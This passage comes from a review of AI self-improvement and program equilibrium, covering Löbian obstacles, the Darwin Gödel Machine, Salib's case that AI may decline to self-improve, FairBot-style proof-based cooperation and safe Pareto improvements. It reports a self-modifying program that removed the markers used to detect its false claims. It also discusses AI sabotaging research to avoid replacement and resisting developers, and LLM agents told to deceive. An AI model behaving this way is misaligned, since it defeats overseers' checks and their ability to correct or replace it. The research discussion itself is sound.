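A limited agent may not need to fully solve the Löbian obstacle to prove that its upgraded self will act well. In a comment on *seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, one reader argued that designers could keep the highest level of the learning algorithm fixed and still let the system beneath it become very powerful. That might make it easier to show that the system has certain desirable properties. An agent with a fixed verifier could add memory and improve its suggester any number of times,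 because it would still check every proposal in the same way. But the agent could never improve the verifier, and would still have to protect it from damage.

### Testing instead of proving

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, drops the requirement for proof. The machine keeps a collection of programs that write software using a language model, an AI system that generates text and code. In each round, it selects one program, which rewrites part of its own code to produce a new version. The machine tests the new version on a set of programming tasks and adds it to the collection if it still works. It keeps the older versions because a program with a mediocre score may become the ancestor of a much better one.

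Over 80 rounds, the best program's score on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The improvements included better tools for editing files and a step that generated several solutions before choosing one. Neither the language model nor the process that selected and tested the programs changed. The machine therefore had the sort of fixed upper level that would let designers avoid some of the problems of self-reference.

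Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle because it doesn't need a general guarantee about what the successor will prove, but it provides much weaker evidence than a proof. A program that causes a disaster in 3 per cent of situations has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 100 independent tests, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.048. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tests. Daily tests also can't establish, however many are run, whether an agent that keeps postponing a button press until the next day will ever press the button.

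A program that modifies itself can also learn to pass a test without doing what the testers want. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce how often their programs falsely claimed to have used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims. The researchers noticed because they could read the code and trace its history. That would be harder with a successor much more intelligent than them.

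Testing works better for hardware than for goals. An agent can build a new processor beside the old one, run the same tasks on both, and switch over only if the answers agree. The old processor then serves as a backup. Such tests can't show what the agent will do with its extra speed, but they can greatly reduce the chance of a breakdown, a risk that a proof about code can't address.

### Could an agent decline to improve?

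An agent that can't be sure its successor will act well might decide not to build one. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that many capable AI systems would make this choice, because the standard reasons for people to fear a more capable AI also apply to the AI that would create it. The successor might have different goals, and might want resources that the original is using, including its hardware. Writers on AI risk often assume instead that an AI would improve itself as soon as it could, because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

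Salib's example is an AI that learned to make paper clips. If it builds a better AI with the same reward formula, and the formula counts only the clips each machine makes itself, it has created a stronger competitor. Sharing one reward between the two machines doesn't solve the problem, because AI systems often learn goals that differ from the ones used to train them. One AI was rewarded for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a world with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. Similarly, the first paper-clip maker might have come to value bending metal, while its successor might discover that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but the original would consider it a failure.

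An AI couldn't easily copy its real goals into a new system either, because in current systems they are spread across billions of numerical parameters that nobody knows how to interpret. Salib concludes that aligning a successor, meaning giving it the goals its creator wants, is about as hard for an AI as for people. An AI's actions then depend on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, recognise the risk, and align its successor.

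| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Salib's first estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise risk, align | Improves itself at first, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise risk | Improves itself without pausing | High |
| Recognise risk, then the other two in either order | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

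Salib thinks AI systems will become able to recognise the risk first, then to improve themselves, and only later to solve alignment. Most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts progress will level off when AI systems reach roughly human ability, if the systems can influence it. If alignment is easier than he expects, people will probably solve it soon too, so he considers that possibility fairly safe as well.

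An AI that recognises this risk may still have reason to take it. Suppose it values its present prospects at 0.3, an aligned successor at 1, and a misaligned one at 0. It should build the successor if the chance of alignment is above 30 per cent. Salib notes that people are likely to stop running old systems when better ones arrive. An AI that expected this might value its present prospects at only 0.05, and would then accept a 10 per cent chance of alignment. He suggests that such an AI might try to prevent its replacement by sabotaging research, such as by adding bugs to code or corrupting data. But that would be risky too, and building a successor might seem the better option.

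Competition could have a similar effect. Each of several AI systems might prefer that none of them improve, but still improve itself for fear that the others will. Salib answers that AI systems may be better than people at cooperating, because there might be few of them and they could show one another their code. But if, as he argues earlier, an AI's goals are so hard to read that it can't copy them into a successor, showing its code to a rival may not reveal them either. Salib acknowledges that this could be a hard problem. Exact copies could still predict one another without understanding how they work.

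People may also improve AI systems regardless of what those systems prefer. Salib's argument concerns systems that choose to improve themselves, so he excludes tools that are unaware of their own goals, even if people use them to design better AI. He agrees that such tools would be a serious danger. His prediction of a plateau therefore depends on AI systems having both a reason to resist their developers and the ability to do so.

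Salib's case is weakest for hardware. He accepts that an AI that only made its own machine faster would be taking a fairly limited, low-risk step, since it wouldn't need to retrain itself or create a rival. He still sees two reasons for caution. One is that the AI might have to carry out large projects that people would notice, such as building a chip factory, but this wouldn't apply to an AI that could rent faster computers. The other is that much greater speed might change what the AI values, just as a human mind running thousands of times faster would probably come to see the slow world around it very differently. This is harder to dismiss, but it is a reason to increase speed gradually rather than not at all.

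## How can two agents prove that they will cooperate?

Salib suggested that AI systems might show one another their code to avoid a race to improve themselves. Game theorists have studied this kind of openness since the 1980s. Their usual test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation earns each player 2, mutual defection earns each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is normally the better choice for each player, but the game changes if each hands the decision to a program that can read the other program's code before choosing.

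### Cooperating only with copies

Moshe Tennenholtz gave the standard definition of *program equilibrium* in 2004. It is a set of programs that can read one another's code, where no player gains by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. It is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which players choose programs.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea further back, to the 1960s, when Anatol Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in the same position will reason identically, so each should expect the other to match its choice. In the 1980s, Ken Binmore considered players that are Turing machines and exchange their code before the game, but he still thought cooperation was irrational. In the same decade, Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each found a program that cooperates with itself and never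 cooperates with an opponent that defects.

Their program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. A player who switches to any other program faces a CliqueBot that defects, and so gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

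This kind of cooperation breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of adding a comment to one copy. Computers ignore comments, so the two programs still do the same thing. But their texts no longer match, so both defect and each player gets 1. The same happens if one programmer writes in Python and the other in C++. A player could list other programs to accept, but someone would have to choose them in advance.

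A more natural approach is to look at what the opponent does instead of how its code is written. A program could run the opponent's code and copy its choice. This works against a program that always cooperates or always defects. But if two programs that use this approach meet, each simulates the other without end, so neither reaches a decision. Faster hardware doesn't help, because it only starts new simulations sooner.

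### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A program can sometimes prove what another will do without running it. Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. If there is no such proof, FairBot defects.

Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so it might seem that both would fail to find a proof and defect. Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". As before, □ means "there is a proof in PA that". PA can prove each of the following lines.

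| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B, and □B → A | Each FairBot's code makes it cooperate if there is a proof that the other cooperates |
| 2 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | Combines the two halves of line 1 |
| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of two statements together yields a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | Follows from lines 3 and 2 |
| 5 | A and B | Löb's theorem, applied to line 4 |

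Line 4 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, "if this is provable, then it is true", so PA proves that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and therefore cooperates. Löb's theorem makes this agreement possible, although it also prevents an agent from trusting its successor's proofs.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows how the FairBots avoid an endless chain of reasoning about each other. It uses a sentence S that refers to itself:

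$$S \;\leftrightarrow\; (\Box S \to \text{both FairBots cooperate}).$$

Suppose PA proves S. PA can check that proof, so it also proves □S. Combining S with □S gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate, and once such a proof exists, they do. So if S is provable, both FairBots cooperate. This is what S states, so the argument is a proof of S. S is therefore provable, and both FairBots cooperate. The argument has a fixed, finite length, and neither program has to act before the other.

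The result depends on requiring a proof for cooperation rather than for defection. Suppose a program instead cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it sounds more trusting than FairBot. The proof is the same five lines with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

FairBot is also safe against DefectBot, a program that always defects. To cooperate, FairBot would need a proof that DefectBot cooperates. If everything PA proves is true, no such proof exists, so FairBot defects and both get 1. By the same reasoning, any opponent that FairBot cooperates with also cooperates, and gets 2. If FairBot defects, the opponent gets at most 1. No program can earn more than 2 against FairBot, so a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

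Because FairBot considers only what the opponent does, it cooperates with versions of itself that have extra comments or use another programming language.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the extra point. PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds two proofs, one that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and another that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

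PrudentBot needs a stronger theory than PA for its second test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent theory would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires assuming that PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so PrudentBot looks for the second proof in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. If it used PA for both tests, it couldn't cooperate with its own copies.

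The table shows how many points the program on the left earns against each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column. FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with PrudentBot, so it has to consider how they treat a third program to tell them apart. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program of this type considers only how the opponent treats the program itself, it can't cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot.

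Barasz and colleagues defend defecting against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, which some people may think is wrong. They give the example of someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, and nobody thinks the host should cooperate in return by spreading the virus. The argument is reasonable for viruses, which can't respond to how anyone treats them, but it is less convincing if other agents are watching and prefer partners who don't exploit generous agents.

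No program does best against every opponent. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with everything except X. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets a payoff of 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets only 1. The researchers argue that programs like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but they found no precise definition of optimality that PrudentBot meets.

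### Proofs of limited length

A computer can't run FairBot as described so far, because the search never ends when no proof exists. Critch considers a version that stops after checking every proof of up to k characters. He asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists how two such programs would play when k is very large. All of them either guessed wrongly that the programs would defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

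To show that they cooperate, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate", and let □ with the subscript f(k) mean "there is a proof of at most f(k) characters that". If the theory proves

$$\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\to p(k)\qquad\text{for all } k,$$

then it also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For two FairBots, f(k) is k, and the required statement follows from their code.

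The theorem requires f(k) to grow fast enough to leave room for the argument about S. Part of that argument proves that another proof exists, and doing so may take more characters than the other proof contains. Let E(n) be the number of characters needed to prove that an n-character proof exists. Then f(k) must eventually exceed every multiple of E(c log k), for any constant c. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in well-designed proof systems, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

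The logarithm appears because a proof about these FairBots has to contain the number k. In binary, 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 333 digits. In the traditional notation of Peano arithmetic, 5 is written as a zero preceded by five copies of the letter S, so writing k would take more than the k characters allowed. Critch therefore assumes a system in which numbers can be written compactly and proofs can use abbreviations.

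As a made-up example, suppose the shortest proof of cooperation takes 5,000 + 20 log₂ k characters, where k is the length limit on the proofs the FairBots can find. If k is 5,000, the proof is too long to find, so they defect. If k is 6,000, the proof takes about 5,250 characters, so they find it and cooperate. Critch shows that a threshold like this exists but doesn't calculate it for any real system.

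His theorem also covers two different programs with different limits on proof length, if each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will. Each must allow longer proofs when the opponent's code is longer, and both limits must be above some threshold. A program with too low a limit will defect even if its opponent is willing to cooperate.

Better hardware can therefore let an agent make agreements that it couldn't make before. If raising its limit takes both players past the threshold, each earns 2 instead of 1. But an exhaustive search of texts of up to 5,250 characters in an alphabet of 32 symbols would have to check about 10⁷⁹⁰⁰ texts, and a machine 32 times as fast could search texts only one character longer in the same time. A practical agent would have to search for proofs more selectively.

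Recent work has made the proofs easier to check. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) wrote the theory of limited proof searches in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They believe they are the first to do this, though some of their results depend on an open question about how long certain proofs must be. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), they also built a system that automatically writes proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs. This makes it more plausible that agents could find such proofs without searching through every possible text, at least when the programs are simple.

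Even if two FairBots can find the proof in time, a causal decision theorist might object that either could gain a point by defecting. Critch imagines them running in separate rooms and printing their answers simultaneously, so that what one prints has no effect on what the other prints. But each FairBot's code affects its opponent before the FairBot acts. If that code led it to defect, the other FairBot would have found no proof of cooperation and would have defected too, so one never defects while the other cooperates.

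### Simulations that end by chance

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes a program that can cooperate without formal proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's choice. It is called the ε-grounded FairBot because the chance of immediate cooperation lets the simulations end.

When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each program in the chain has probability ε of ending it, so the average number of programs, including the one that started the chain, is

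$$\varepsilon+2(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon+3(1-\varepsilon)^2\varepsilon+\cdots=\frac1\varepsilon.$$

With ε = 0.1, the average chain has 10 programs. About one chain in 200 has more than 50, since 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. However long the chain is, its last program cooperates, the one before it copies that choice, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the end of the chain as the first round.

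This slightly lowers the program's score against DefectBot. With ε = 0.1, the program cooperates a tenth of the time and averages 0.9, while DefectBot averages 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. DefectBot would have earned 2 by cooperating. In general, defecting earns 1 + 2ε, so it beats cooperating only when ε is above 1/2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 because it uses payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1.

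Whether two copies of such a program are in equilibrium depends on its exact rule. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* discusses NicerBot, which uses a prediction of the opponent's behaviour, such as a reflective oracle could supply, instead of a simulation. It cooperates with a probability ε higher than the opponent's. If ε is 0.1, NicerBot always cooperates with an opponent that cooperates 90 per cent of the time. That opponent earns an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1, more than the 2 it would earn by always cooperating, so two NicerBots are not an equilibrium. Oesterheld's program would cooperate with the same opponent only 91 per cent of the time, and the opponent would earn an average of 1.92.

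Agents that use different methods can still reach an agreement. Oesterheld proves that FairBot and the grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. PA can prove from the grounded FairBot's code that it cooperates if FairBot does, and from FairBot's code that FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the grounded FairBot does. PA can therefore prove that if there is a proof that the grounded FairBot cooperates, then it cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA can then prove that the grounded FairBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates too.

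PrudentBot needs a small change to join them, because the grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. If ε is 0.1, PrudentBot must accept opponents that defect against DefectBot at least 90 per cent of the time, instead of requiring them to defect every time. With that change, all of these programs cooperate with one another, but CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

Simulation becomes harder with three players. Suppose each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.9. Each program then starts 1.8 new simulations on average, so the tenth generation would contain about 357. The chance s that all the simulations eventually stop is the smaller solution of s = 0.1 + 0.9s², which is 1/9, so there is an 89 per cent chance that the simulations never stop.

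*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that simulating one randomly chosen opponent doesn't always solve this. In its example, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points each, or defect, which gives 8 points to the defector alone. Player 1 can leave the points as they are or move 3 points between players 2 and 3, in either direction. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6 points.

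If player 2 defects, it gets 11. Player 1 can reduce that to 8 by moving 3 points to player 3, which isn't enough to make defection unprofitable. Player 3 also has to punish player 2 by withholding its cooperation, which leaves player 2 with only 5. But if player 1 simulates only player 3 and sees player 3 defect, it can't tell whether player 3 is punishing player 2 or defecting for its own gain.

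Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats the count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. To find out what happened in those rounds, it simulates all the players with numbers removed from the start of the sequence. Each simulation therefore has fewer earlier rounds than the program that started it, and the process stops because a program with no earlier rounds chooses immediately. Player 1 can then see who defected first.

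With shared random numbers, programs that simulate each other can achieve any outcome the players can reach together that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Tennenholtz had proved a similar result for programs that compare code. Cooper and colleagues show that without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve all of Tennenholtz's outcomes, although it still works in their three-player example.

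### Language models that read and write programs

Until recently, researchers knew more about how carefully designed programs would play one another than about how competitors' programs would. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where arbitrary programs received each other's code, the top three ignored it and played randomly. Language models can both read and write programs, which has made new experiments possible.

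In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models understand strategies written as code. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered 88.0 per cent correctly when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84.2 per cent when they replaced all names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on programs that make random choices.

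Agents based on another model, Kimi-K2, then wrote programs to play each other. In each of ten runs, two agents wrote new programs ten times, and each pair of programs played ten rounds of a game. The programs could read each other's code, and an agent could see its opponent's previous program before rewriting its own. Some agents were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to use deception when it helped.

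The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but scored only moderately better than the honest ones they played. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types would spread if higher-scoring agents became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over and persist, depending on the starting mix. In a game where agents collect coins on a grid, those that simply maximised their score took over.

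These experiments show that models can write programs that respond to other programs, but they are a weak test of program equilibrium. The agents met repeatedly, so they could reward or punish past behaviour without reading code. Their programs read the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the agents moved towards simple strategies like tit-for-tat. The one-shot game would be a better test, because agents can sustain cooperation in it only by reading each other's code.

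Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, used o4-mini to rewrite one player's program in response to the other's, with feedback from test games. This method quickly found the best joint outcome in three simple coordination games, but its results were unstable in a harder task where the players collected food together. The players' interests coincided in all of these games, so neither had any reason to cheat.

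Glass replaced programs with strategies written in plain English. One player, the dictator, reads the other's strategy and then either splits a sum equally or keeps it all. Nine strategies each played both roles against every strategy, including themselves. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required. A strategy called Mirror, which shares if the other player would share with it, much like FairBot, finished first. The strategy that always shares finished eighth, and the one that always takes finished ninth. With 60 units to divide, Glass's scoring formula gives totals of about 59.1 for Mirror, 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking.

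Glass points out that when two Mirrors meet, both sharing and both taking are consistent with their rule. For FairBot, Löb's theorem settles which outcome occurs. In the tournament, this depended on the language model's judgment, which was that they share. Using a model as the judge lets strategies recognise each other even when they are worded differently, but the model can also misread them. Players also cannot cheat, because the judge applies each player's published strategy.

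### Access to the code

A FairBot's proof is about the code it was given, which may not be the code its opponent runs. If a player shows FairBot's code but runs DefectBot, the proof is still valid, but the real FairBot cooperates and gets 0 while the player gets 3. Barasz and colleagues list perfectly reliable code exchange as one of their model's artificial features.

An embedded agent might check the other agent's code by inspecting its memory, as Botworld's trader does. But it would also need to know that the processor runs what is in the memory, and that no other machine can override the output. Hardware can also fail. Suppose the opponent's machine runs the inspected program with probability h and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2h on average, so the agreement is better than mutual defection only if h is above 1/2. FairBot doesn't calculate this, so its designers would have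 to decide when the hardware is reliable enough to let it play.

Even honest agents may be unable to show all their code. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only a probability for each program the opponent might have submitted. With perfect information, the true program has probability 1. If the probabilities are the same whatever the opponent submits, a program can't respond to the opponent's choice, so only mutual defection is stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their experiments, more information about opponents made it possible to sustain more cooperation.

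An agreement might hold even if the programs sometimes misjudge each other. Suppose a program cooperates when it judges that its opponent will, and each judgment is wrong with probability e. An opponent that cooperates gets 2(1 − e) on average, and one that defects gets 3e + (1 − e) = 1 + 2e, so cooperating is better when e is below 1/4. At o4-mini's error rate of 12 per cent, the opponent would get 1.76 by cooperating and 1.24 by defecting. But the programs in that test came from an existing library, and a competitor trying to hide a defection could probably cause more errors.

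### Proof systems and computing time

Barasz and colleagues show that two agents can agree by proof using different theories, as long as both accept everything that some suitable common theory proves. Two FairBots can cooperate even if their theories contradict each other, for instance if one includes the axiom that PA is consistent and the other the axiom that it isn't.

However, a FairBot with a false axiom is not safe. Suppose an opponent cooperates if PA proves that 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. PA is consistent, so this opponent always defects. But a FairBot that has the false axiom that PA is inconsistent can prove that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and gets a payoff of 0. A shared theory is enough for an agreement, but to be safe, each agent also needs its theory to be correct about its opponents.

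It may also be very hard to prove anything useful about some agents. Cooper and colleagues note that proofs about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible to find, while running the network is easy. *Math for AI safety* reports that supporters of simulation also consider it more robust than proof.

Simulating another agent is slow when that agent has faster hardware. If its processor is 100 times as fast and it takes an hour to decide, the slower agent needs 100 hours to simulate that decision. An agent that upgrades its hardware and uses the extra speed to think more can therefore become harder for others to check. A proof could avoid this problem, because the length of a proof about a program doesn't have to depend on how long the program runs. The faster agent would then have an incentive to keep the code that decides whether to cooperate short and easy to reason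 about.

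## What happens when agents can bargain over terms and change themselves?

Two FairBots in the Prisoner's Dilemma have only one deal to look for. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so each program searches for a proof of the same outcome. Bargaining is harder because several deals are usually better for both agents than conflict, and the agents rank those deals differently.

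Suppose two agents can share 10 units of a resource. Each submits a program that demands 4, 5 or 6 units. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each agent gets what it demanded, and otherwise both get nothing. Splits of 6–4, 5–5 and 4–6 are all Nash equilibria, because an agent that raises its demand gets nothing and one that lowers it gets less.

Suppose an agent expects the other to demand 4 with probability p and 6 otherwise. Demanding 4 gives it 4 for certain, and demanding 6 gives it 6p on average, so demanding 6 is better if p is above 2/3. If each agent is 70 per cent sure that the other will demand 4, each expects 4.2 units from demanding 6. Both programs therefore demand 6, which is the best choice given each agent's beliefs, but those beliefs cannot both be right. The total comes to 12, and both agents get nothing.

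Letting the programs read each other's code doesn't prevent this. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows why with two AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time. In the example of the 10 units, suppose a program demands 4 if the other program always demands 6, and demands 6 otherwise. This design is sensible because it avoids a clash with a program that won't give way and takes the larger share from one that will. But an agent that expects to face it should submit a program that always demands 6. If both agents reason this way, both programs demand 6 and the agents get nothing.

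Löb's theorem doesn't determine the split either. Suppose each program names one split and accepts it if there is a proof that the other program accepts the same one. If both name 5–5, the argument that two FairBots cooperate also shows that these programs agree. If one names 6–4 and the other 4–6, no such proof exists.

### Programs that agree on the target

FairBot, the grounded FairBot and a slightly modified PrudentBot can all cooperate with one another because they are designed to reach the same outcome. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that they can also cooperate with CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem to prove this about the grounded FairBot, which either cooperates immediately or copies its opponent, because the implication follows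 directly from the grounded FairBot's code. Every pairing of the programs that Oesterheld found compatible is also an equilibrium, since cooperating is the best reply to each of them. But his result covers only the Prisoner's Dilemma, and he notes that in general games none of these methods is enough to reach all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs can.

Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is hard to guess from a program's description how it will behave. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives several surprising examples. Two CIMCICs cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each seems to be stuck waiting for the other. CUPOD cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, yet two copies of it defect against each other. It never exploits a cooperator, and if its proofs are limited to 10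 characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because the proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that.

Critch and colleagues could not determine what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. They conjecture that neither finds a proof, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. An argument from the apparent symmetry between the two designs fails because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker.

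Critch and colleagues also apply these results to human institutions. Two companies might cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they open their records to each other, they could behave like two CUPODs and start to defect. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to adopt FairBot-like policies before revealing how they work. The advice assumes that institutions reason enough like proof-searching programs for the theorems to apply, which the paper suggests but does not establish.

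Critch and colleagues make the problem harder by adding a third action to the Prisoner's Dilemma, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection 1 and mutual encroachment 0. A natural program would try for mutual cooperation, fall back on mutual defection, and encroach only if both failed. The researchers left building such a program with limited proof searches as an open problem, because the search for the fallback has to depend on the earlier search having failed. Both players in this game rank the three matching outcomes in the same order, but agents dividing 10 units don't agree on how to rank the possible divisions.

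### Improving on conflict without agreeing on what is fair

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every agent at least as well off, whatever would have happened without the change. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduce the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) with the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each sends a negotiator, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army.

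| | Armed, demands | Armed, refrains | Unarmed, demands | Unarmed, refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed, demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Armed, refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Unarmed, demands | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Unarmed, refrains | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so both negotiators will raise one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war in which each country loses 3. The governments don't know how likely war is, because they don't know how their negotiators will bargain.

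The governments can instead tell their negotiators to stay unarmed but to treat a clash of demands as if it still cost each side 3. To the negotiators, the unarmed game has the same payoffs as the armed one. If they play identical games in the same way, they will make the same demands as before. But when both demand the desert, each country actually gets 1 instead of −3, and all the other results stay the same.

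Suppose each negotiator would demand the desert half of the time. Each country then averages ¼ × (−3) + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 1 = 0 in the armed game and 1 in the unarmed game. If each negotiator demanded the desert only a quarter of the time, disarming would still raise the average, from 0.75 to 1. The governments don't need to know which frequency is right or agree on who deserves the desert. But each government's instruction must apply only if the other gives the same one, because a country that disarmed alone would lose 5.

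Much depends on the negotiators continuing to act as if a clash were costly. If one of them knows that a clash is now harmless and demands the desert more often, the other country may end up worse off than before. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, therefore ask in a research agenda what an agent should check before joining such a scheme. The agent could require its counterpart to make the same demands whether or not the agent joins. That may not be enough. The counterpart might demand 60 per cent in both cases, but only because it expects the scheme to make any clash less harmful. If it had known in advance that the agent would refuse to join, it might have demanded 50. The researchers haven't settled whether an agent also needs protection against this.

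DiGiovanni and colleagues build renegotiation into the programs. Each program has a default demand and checks what would happen if both defaults went ahead. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. For example, if both demand 6 by default and would get nothing, they could switch to 4 each or 5 each. But if one program proposes 6–4 and the other 4–6, the defaults stand and both get nothing.

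To reduce this problem, each program can list the outcomes it would accept and adjust its list after reading the other program. The programs then pick an outcome that appears on both lists. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, neither agent has a reason to leave out outcomes that would guarantee each agent what it would get from its worst efficient deal. In the example, that is 4 units each, because the efficient deals are 6–4, 5–5 and 4–6. If the agents could also demand all 10 units, each agent's worst efficient deal would give it nothing, so the guarantee would be worthless.

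The main assumption is that an agent doesn't expect others to punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this plausible but not certain. In its agenda, the Center also notes that the published program offers its fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. It adds that the agents must be able to check how each program would have responded to programs it never encounters.

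Payments make more improvements possible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, consider a game of Chicken in which two players can dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9, and if both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and to let the words determine what they really do. Their agreement moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays the same. This is possible because one of the players has another move that earns the two of them more in total, and payments share the gain. Since the new game has the same structure, each player should write down the action they would have chosen in the original game.

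In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's experiments on randomly generated games, safe improvements were considerably more common and larger with payments. But all these schemes depend on agents keeping their promises, and an agent that can rewrite itself may be able to break them.

### Changes after the deal

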